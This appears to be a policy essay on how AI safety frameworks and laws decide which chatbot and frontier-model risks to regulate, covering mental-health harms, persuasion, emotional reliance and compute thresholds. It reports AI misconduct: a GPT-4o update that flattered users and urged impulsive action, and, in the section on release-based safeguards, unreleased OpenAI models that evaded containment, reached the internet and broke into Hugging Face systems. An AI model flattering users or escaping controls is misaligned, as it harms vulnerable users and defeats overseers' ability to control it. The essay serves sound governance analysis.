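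The figures show that many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT. If it responded well to 99% of the 1.2 million and badly to the rest, 12,000 people a week would get a bad response at a dangerous moment. Even an accurate count would not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since any group of 800 million people includes many who are in crisis. Some of them may get useful help from a chatbot in the middle of the night.

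How well a chatbot responds to users in distress can change quickly. OpenAI tested an updated version of its GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. The update met the company's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released two months earlier. On suicide and self-harm the figures were 91% and 77%, and on emotional reliance 97% and 50%. OpenAI chose hard cases, so ordinary failure rates should be much lower. It also wrote the standards, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Both versions had the same general purpose, so a trigger based on purpose would have classed them together despite the difference in their results.

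### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o led ChatGPT to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, so this score can reward flattery. The new score and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

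OpenAI's checks before release missed the new model's tendency to flatter users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users and severe dangers such as bioweapons, and none measured flattery. Users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

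OpenAI noticed a fault in the update and reversed it within days, which partly supports treating chatbots as low-stakes. But Christiano's argument about low stakes also requires a good measure of what is going wrong, and OpenAI had relied on a bad one, since a person who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may still give it a thumbs-up every day. The company did not report any injuries from the update, so the episode is evidence more about its safeguards than about harm.

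OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. The product had gained a new use that no one at the company had decided on. A provider that classifies a system before release, based on its own documents, can easily miss such a change.

### What shows that chatbots cause harm

#### Lawsuits

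Several families blame chatbots for a death. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that she agreed to settle with both companies in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle other families' cases. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the settlements do not establish whether the chatbots caused the alleged harm.

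OpenAI faces many more claims. A California court has combined the mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits that it expects to join that proceeding. One concerns a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers say he had no history of mental illness. The other two plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused their psychosis.

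Eight state attorneys general sued the company the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share lawyers and large identical passages, so we should not treat them as eight independent sources of evidence.

Some claims involve advice rather than companionship. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT planned a schedule for her to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive. If the allegation is true, a general-purpose chatbot caused the kind of harm that people associate with medical software.

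These are all allegations, and OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. But a court can examine a possible cause more directly in chatbot cases than in cases about feeds, because the transcript shows what the chatbot said to a particular person and when. The court must still decide what would have happened otherwise.

#### Heavy use

In a 2025 trial, Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to type or talk to a chatbot for four weeks, and also randomised whether their conversations were personal. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, so this finding is only a correlation, and lonely people may have used the chatbot more. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones made people slightly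 lonelier but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot.

#### Evidence of benefit

Some of the better causal evidence favours chatbots. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by about half among its users, more than among people on a waiting list.

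These results don't show that months of unsupervised use are safe. Staff monitored Therabot's conversations, and the companion experiments were short. Like the experiments on feeds, these studies would probably miss rare injuries, so chatbots may comfort most of the people who confide in them and still badly harm a few. In that case, a legislator would want safeguards that protect those few without taking the product away from everyone else.

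### The American exemption for wellness products

In the United States, a chatbot that affects people's mental health is a medical device only if it has a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. Under its general wellness policy, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also does not enforce device requirements against a product that is both intended only for general wellness *and* low-risk to safety.

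Suppose a company has one companion app and three possible advertisements for it:

- "Treats depression" gives the app a medical purpose, so device law applies.
- "Helps you manage everyday stress" is a wellness claim, so the policy exempts the app if its risk is low.
- "A friend who is always there" makes no health claim, so the app is not a device and needs no exemption.

The app and its users could be the same in all three cases. Requiring both conditions is the cautious choice for an exemption, but the low-risk condition adds no protection in the case of the third advertisement, since device law never covered the app. It may add none in the case of the second either. In 2016 Congress removed software from the definition of a device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. This exclusion has no separate test of risk.

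The policy has a sensible aim, since without some exemption the FDA might have to spend its time on meditation timers and step counters. The policy works less well for a product that people consult about problems its advertisements don't mention.

### Laws triggered by what a chatbot does

Some legislators have therefore written triggers based on function. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The operator must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is not human. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be children to take a break. People injured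 by a violation can sue.

California's law exempts chatbots used *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general-purpose chatbot that helps with spreadsheets and also keeps people company probably isn't exempt, however it is marketed. California has in effect adopted the capability test that BSA objects to in Europe. Almost any good chatbot can meet some social needs, so the law may cover many harmless products. However, its duties are much lighter than those for high-risk systems under the AI Act.

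New York's law on AI companions took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025, and has similar duties on suicide and disclosure, but its scope is narrower. It covers only systems designed to simulate a continuing human-like relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue on personal matters. A company could argue that its chatbot is outside the law because it never asks about feelings unless the user raises them first. That might be an easy change, and a lonely user could become just as attached to the chatbot.

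The EU has a function-based rule too. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) explains that Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, while the high-risk duties remain on hold.

| Rule | What triggers it | A general-purpose chatbot used for company |
|---|---|---|
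| AI Act, Annex III | A listed use | Not high-risk for that use |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Direct interaction with people | Covered |
| US medical-device law | A medical purpose | Not covered unless marketed for treatment |
| California's SB 243 | Capable of meeting social needs, with exemptions | Probably covered |
| New York's companion law | Designed to simulate a relationship through three features | Depends on whether it has all three |

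Article 50 has the broadest trigger in the table, but its duty to tell users they are talking to an AI does little for companion users, because most people who confide in ChatGPT already know that it is software. The American requirements to have a procedure for suicidal users address the danger more directly, although a procedure that only displays a helpline number may not be enough for someone who has spent months confiding in a chatbot.

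## How AI companies choose which severe risks to track

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of the policy it uses to decide which risks can delay a release. The new version removed persuasion from the list of risks, which had never included emotional dependence on a chatbot. Ten days later, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

AI companies set out which severe risks they track in policies known as frontier safety frameworks. A company names the risks it considers most severe, sets a capability threshold for each, and promises certain safeguards once a model reaches the threshold. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft and add safeguards against misuse before releasing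 it. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and counted twelve companies with them in 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common elements it lists include conditions for halting development.

A company's criteria for listing a risk matter because a risk left off the list has no threshold, so no test result can trigger safeguards against it.

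### OpenAI's five criteria

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is all of the following:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
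- **Net new:** nobody could have brought about the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible remedy can prevent it.

This trigger is conjunctive, although its last condition contains an "or." Three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

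OpenAI also has a second tier, Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to study these and develop better tests. Nuclear weapons are in this tier, partly because nobody can fully study the danger without access to classified information. A risk can therefore stay in the framework even if it is hard to measure, but persuasion is in neither tier.

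### Why persuasion fell off the list

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories (OpenAI, 2023). A model reached the highest risk level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The 2025 version says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but does not say which criterion they fail.

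It is probably not plausibility. An extremist group could use a persuasive model to incite violence in thousands of private conversations at once.

Persuasion can also be net new, depending on who does it. Suppose a group wants to have a ten-minute conversation with each of a million voters. Human callers would need about 167,000 hours, which would cost $2.5 million at $15 an hour. A government could have paid for that in 2021, but a small extremist group probably could not. The criterion refers to cost and to the kind of perpetrator, so persuasion could meet it if a model made such a campaign cheap.

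Measurement is harder, but partly possible. In the method that Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to an AI model, with or without explicit steering, or to a comparison without AI. They then measure attitudes again and observe how people behave. This can show how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. It is much less clear that success in such an experiment would "closely track" the potential for thousands of deaths.

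The severity criterion excludes most of what people fear from AI persuasion because it covers only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. If a campaign of AI-written lies changed the result of a national election without violence, nobody would have died, and the economic damage would be very hard to estimate.

Persuasion also has trouble meeting the last criterion. People usually change their minds over weeks or months, and opponents have time to respond. But an election result is hard to reverse once the winner takes office, so the harm is arguably irremediable. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this criterion is the only technical explanation he can find for dropping persuasion. OpenAI itself cites its definition of severe harm. Both explanations may be right, since failing any one criterion is enough to exclude a risk.

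### Emotional reliance on a chatbot

OpenAI has not published an assessment of emotional reliance against the five criteria, but we can attempt one.

The lawsuits against chatbot companies allege a causal path from reliance to death, which is enough to meet the plausibility criterion. The severity criterion could in principle be met too, because OpenAI's definition does not require all the victims to suffer in the same event, so separate injuries could add up to "thousands". Two thousand grave injuries would amount to about one for every 450,000 weekly ChatGPT users. Nobody knows whether the real number is anywhere near that high.

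OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* is less favourable to adding up injuries. It gives as an example of severe harm more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property losses, "arising from a single incident". If 60 people died separately after confiding in the same chatbot, that would presumably be 60 incidents. The framework's full definition is broader and doesn't strictly exclude those deaths, but the example directs attention towards disasters rather than aggregate harm.

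The measurability criterion is a poor fit for dependence on chatbots. OpenAI already tests whether its chatbot responds well to users who are becoming dependent, but those tests measure behaviour, and the criterion requires tests of capability. The ability to be warm, attentive and good at remembering what people say can make users dependent, but it also comforts lonely users. A threshold for that ability would apply to almost any good chatbot.

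Whether reliance is net new depends on how one describes it. People were becoming attached to companion apps before 2021, and had long been attached to other people. But no company could then offer hundreds of millions of people a confidant that was always available and cost almost nothing.

The last criterion is similarly ambiguous, because whether reliance meets it depends on which outcome is assessed. Reliance meets the criterion if the outcome is a suicide, since that harm is immediate and irreversible. It does not if the outcome is dependence, which builds up over months, while the company can change the model within days. Biological weapons avoid this problem because the attack itself is the obvious outcome to assess.

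| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | Persuasion | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes | Partly | Behaviour yes, capability doubtful |
| Severe | Yes | Only with mass violence or enormous losses | Only if thousands of separate injuries occur and count together |
| Net new | Yes | Yes, for poorly funded groups | Depends on how one describes the outcome |
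| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Usually not | Dependence no, suicide yes |

### OpenAI's alternatives and its critics

OpenAI argues that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". This is partly convincing, because a propagandist refused by one company can use another company's model, and labels that identify AI-generated images work best if most companies adopt them. OpenAI supports an industry standard for such labels and state bills in Florida and California on the same subject.

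According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle persuasion outside the framework. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Its usage rules restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for influence operations. OpenAI also studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being.

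Mowshowitz accepts that some work on moderate persuasion risks belongs elsewhere in the company, but he thinks OpenAI should still track extreme ones. He thinks a preparedness framework should cover dangers long before they become problems. He also objects to requiring all five criteria, because the framework then applies only to specific, measurable things that might go wrong. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) also reports criticism from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who thought the company was reducing its safety commitments.

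The alternatives also come later. The framework requires tests before release, whereas investigators usually find an influence operation after it has begun. If a new model is unusually good at manipulation, OpenAI may learn this only from how people have already used it.

Persuasion has since returned in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the EU. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It defines tiers of increasingly dangerous capabilities for the other three but not for manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A general rule against deploying models with unacceptable risks still applies, but without tiers outsiders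 can't easily tell when deploying a model would break it.

The category covers the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples. This description does not fit well when a lonely person becomes dependent on a chatbot without anyone having planned it.

### Google, Meta and Anthropic

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers powerful models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

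This threshold is conjunctive. The model must be powerful, someone must be able to misuse it, the change must be systematic and substantial, and Google must have identified the context as high-stakes. The last condition resembles the sector condition in the European Commission's 2020 plan. If Google identified personal finance as high-stakes, the threshold could cover a model that persuades people to hand over their savings, but it might not cover a companion chatbot that gradually persuades a user to stop seeing friends.

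The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which a "threat actor" uses a model to cause harm. Emotional reliance usually involves no threat actor, only a user who wants company and a provider that wants a popular product. Such cases fall outside the category however many people they affect.

The 2026 version also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. A model that reaches one gets a lighter assessment and proportionate safeguards. Google has so far set these levels for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation. It may add others. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the research centre GovAI, supports the lower thresholds because they make Google act earlier,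 but criticises the company for not explaining how "significant" harm from weapons differs from "severe" harm.

Meta's February 2025 framework influenced OpenAI's criteria, and Mowshowitz traces the "instantaneous or irremediable" condition to it. Meta reserved its highest risk level for a model that would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic outcome. Read strictly, this condition becomes harder to meet as competitors catch up, because if three companies have equally dangerous models, no single model uniquely enables a catastrophe. Meta reduced this problem with a lower risk level for models that would significantly help someone towards a catastrophe, and it planned not to release those models.

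OpenAI and Google also take competitors into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. Google considers what other publicly available models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These comparisons make sense for weapons, since withholding instructions achieves little if a terrorist can get them elsewhere, but less sense for harm that adds up across users. If ten chatbots each seriously harm 1,000 people a year, improving one would spare up to 1,000 people a year even if the other nine did not improve.

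The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy focused on weapons and on AI that could automate AI research, and had no threshold for persuasion. Since then, the company has committed to publishing Risk Reports on its models and to seeking outside review of them under certain conditions, as the GovAI post explains. These reports can cover dangers that have no defined threshold, so it matters less whether the list of tracked risks is right. But the company still decides what to do about the findings. In August 2026, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report in arguing that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

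### Safeguards that start at release

Most of these frameworks have another condition besides capability, which is deployment. OpenAI's has two thresholds. A "High" capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a "Critical" one opens up a new route without precedent. The main safeguards apply under this nested trigger:

*tracked category AND ((High capability AND deployment) OR Critical capability)*

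Some protections apply before release even at the High level. OpenAI must secure the model against theft during development, and a model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the attention to use inside the company but points out that only cyber capability triggers the safeguards against misbehaviour. He also thinks the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

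Google requires its safeguards against misuse only when it deploys a model externally. For models that could accelerate AI research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use, but not for further development.

Safety checks can wait until release if the concern is misuse, because outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach unless they steal it, and both companies have separate security rules for theft. This reasoning doesn't work for a model that does harm without anyone asking it to. During an internal test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model evaded the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the model that was mainly responsible, so a trigger based on release would never have applied to it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety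 rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring this model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that September.

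OpenAI paused a second time after another unreleased research model gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added protection. During the pause it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", because the company also had to consider unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

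#### Three stages and a review before each move

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets new rules that divide a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to outsiders. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains how the safeguards differ. During research, OpenAI mainly isolates the model and monitors it. When staff use the model, it is no longer isolated and can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour, along with monitoring and automatic filters. At release, OpenAI adds protection against malicious customers.

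Safeguards therefore no longer depend on release. However, the checks in the report mostly concern cyberattacks, biological weapons, theft of a model's abilities and models that exceed their instructions. The new rules change when OpenAI looks for dangers much more than which dangers it looks for. A chatbot that encourages users to depend on it could behave as instructed and pass all of these checks.

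OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The August announcement covered monitoring, security and alignment (making models behave as intended) but did not mention persuasion. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was then still working on a framework to make this a formal practice.

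### The case for a short list

Testing takes time and scarce expertise. Suppose a company releases 20 models a year and needs four weeks of expert work to test each model for each risk. Testing for three risks would take 240 weeks of work a year, and testing for ten would take 800. With the same number of experts, the company would test less thoroughly for biological weapons if it tracked ten risks instead of three.

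Measurability also makes a company's promises easier to check. A promise to stop work on a model that becomes "too persuasive" has little value if nobody can tell when that happens, because the company can always claim that it hasn't. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons also leaves room for judgement, but experts can at least test how much a model helps a novice.

A company is also more likely to keep a burdensome commitment if it rarely has to act on it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and that the August pause was its first for safety reasons. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from the security work, and estimated that its new monitoring increased computing use by about 20% for the work it covered. If the same commitment had applied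 to a dozen vaguer risks, the company might have abandoned it much sooner. But the evidence is mixed, because the Hugging Face incident also contributed to the slowdown, and the September pause followed an incident rather than a test result.

These are good reasons to keep the list short for the most demanding duty, halting development, but weaker reasons to leave a risk out of the framework altogether. OpenAI's Research Categories and Google's lower thresholds show that a company can take on lighter duties for risks that are less severe or harder to measure. For emotional reliance, a company could promise to test every major update, publish the results and delay the release if they got much worse. That would be much less burdensome than a pause in training, and it might have caught the flattery update.

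### How binding the other policies are

OpenAI has policies on some risks that its Preparedness Framework excludes. In October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, and a year later it announced new protections for teenagers. The emotional reliance tests could catch an update that makes dependence worse. But the framework has no capability threshold for emotional reliance, so a bad result does not trigger the framework's safeguards.

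OpenAI's rules on persuasion mostly restrict what its customers do. The company can close the account of a customer who breaks its ban on political manipulation, but the ban does not require OpenAI to withhold a model that is unusually good at manipulating people.

OpenAI retains a lot of discretion even over the risks it tracks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI can also change the criteria, as it did in 2025, so a risk can lose its safeguards without becoming less dangerous.

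New laws that require some developers to publish their frameworks may make these promises easier to enforce, but a regulator can only hold a company to what it has promised. OpenAI's governance framework describes in some detail the capabilities that put a model in the top tier for biological weapons, but it sets no tier for manipulation that a regulator could enforce.

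## Laws that select frontier models by compute, revenue and reach

Legislators have turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties, but only for developers of the largest models. The EU, California, New York and South Korea all select those models mainly by how much computation their training required, and some add conditions on revenue or potential harm. A companion chatbot can attract millions of people with a much smaller model, so its developer may fall outside all four sets of rules.

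### Counting computation

Training a model consists largely of multiplying and adding numbers. Each such step is a floating-point operation, and the total for the whole of training is the model's training compute. For most language models, a good estimate is:

*compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about an eighth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the other three.

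Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A developer with 10,000 such chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, for about $14 million. Reaching 10²⁶ would cost about $140 million.

Legislators like compute thresholds because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and because a firm can estimate compute before training starts. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), directs the officials who review its definitions each year to favour tests that are simple, that developers can apply in advance and that outsiders can verify. A test based on actual harm to users would do badly on all three criteria.

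### The EU's presumption and the Commission's power to designate

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this class if it meets either of two conditions:

- It has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.
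- The Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the first condition or learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider can argue at the same time that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not convinced, the model stays in the class. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities, so showing that the firm has few customers presumably would not be enough.

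For the second condition, the Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, reach and the number of registered end users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission weighs the criteria without scoring them or applying a cut-off, so it could designate a popular model that needed little compute.

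#### Three requirements inside the definition

However, the Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), is conjunctive. The risk must be:

*specific to high-impact capabilities AND significant for the EU market AND able to spread at scale through the value chain*

A risk meets the second requirement if it is significant because of either the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An extremely popular chatbot could easily meet this requirement.

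The first requirement is harder for such a chatbot to meet. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. People were growing attached to companion apps long before today's models existed, so a provider could argue that emotional dependence is not specific to advanced capabilities. The Commission could reply that Article 51 allows it to act on equivalent impact, and that the word "impact" would be pointless if only capabilities mattered. Both readings are plausible, and a court might have to choose between them.

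#### Risks under the Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet their duties. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission treats the code as a practical compliance tool comparable to official technical standards, but only the standards would create a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

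Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, rights and society, and apply the three requirements of Article 3(65) to decide which of them are systemic.

The Code defines harmful manipulation much as OpenAI's governance framework does, as strategic distortion aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The category would cover some aggregate harm, such as when a model helps someone mislead millions of voters, even though no single voter suffers much. Like OpenAI's category, it fits unplanned dependence on a chatbot poorly. A signatory could still identify dependence when it searches for other risks, but only if it concluded that the risk is specific to advanced capabilities.

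### California's revenue condition and the single incident

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It has two levels:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
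- A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments and regularly inform the state about risks from models it uses internally.

The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but the revenue condition also exempts small companies *at* the frontier from the fuller duties. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a firm cannot avoid these duties by splitting into subsidiaries. But the duties can lag behind a firm's growth. A start-up that earns $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 will not have them until January 2028.

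A large developer's framework only has to deal with "catastrophic risk", and this definition is conjunctive too. The model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property losses. The harm must arise from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
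- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Separate suicides among a chatbot's users would presumably not count as a single incident, as under the similar wording in OpenAI's governance framework, and the chatbot's conduct would probably not be on the list. A company can therefore meet both the compute and revenue conditions and still have no duty under SB 53 to address such deaths.

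How SB 53 applies to fraud is less clear. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent cheats 1.2 million people out of $1,000 each, a total of $1.2 billion. The law expressly includes theft by false pretence but does not define "incident", so a court would have to decide whether the fraud was one incident or 1.2 million. If the court counted it as one, the small losses could together qualify as a catastrophe.

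SB 53's duty to report incidents is somewhat broader. Developers must report a loss of control that injures even one person, normally within 15 days. California's companion chatbot law, which has no compute or revenue condition, also covers some of the harm that SB 53 leaves out.

### New York's move towards California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a wider definition of a frontier model. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered some distilled models, which are small models trained on a larger model's outputs. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that a distilled model qualified if its compute cost more than $5 million. But the Act defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on training such models. A small firm that distilled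 somebody else's model would not have met the spending condition, so the clause mainly affected the smaller models of large companies.

Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed amendments on 27 March 2026. These amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopt California's compute and revenue thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk, and drop the clause on distillation.

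Some differences remain. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they have good reason to believe it occurred. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new state office and pay a share of its costs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The attorney general can seek these penalties only from large developers, so the state will find it hard to enforce the duties of smaller frontier developers.

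The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. 김 (2026) reports in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* that New York has already begun to register the companies the Act covers.

### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act's safety duties for the most advanced AI apply only if a system meets all three of these conditions, which BSA (2026) sets out in comments to the Korean government:

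- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It uses state-of-the-art technology.
- It could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The third condition is much wider than California's definition of catastrophic risk, since it requires neither a single incident nor a death. A chatbot that made millions of people dependent on it might well meet this condition. But a system must also meet the compute condition, so the third condition can apply only to the very largest models.

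According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), the South Korean government believed in January 2026 that no model anywhere met the criteria. This is surprising because the research group Epoch AI had estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 3 took several times 10²⁶ operations. The government may have doubted such estimates or thought that the model failed another condition. Compute is easy to verify only if developers disclose it.

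Penalties are light. Jie reports that fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000) and apply only if a company ignores an order to correct a violation. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* adds that the government is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm.

The Act does use reach to decide which foreign companies must appoint a local representative. A company without a Korean office must do so if it meets any one of three thresholds: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in the country. The provider of a popular chatbot could therefore qualify regardless of the model's compute, but having a representative does not by itself make a product safer.

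### Four developers under the four laws

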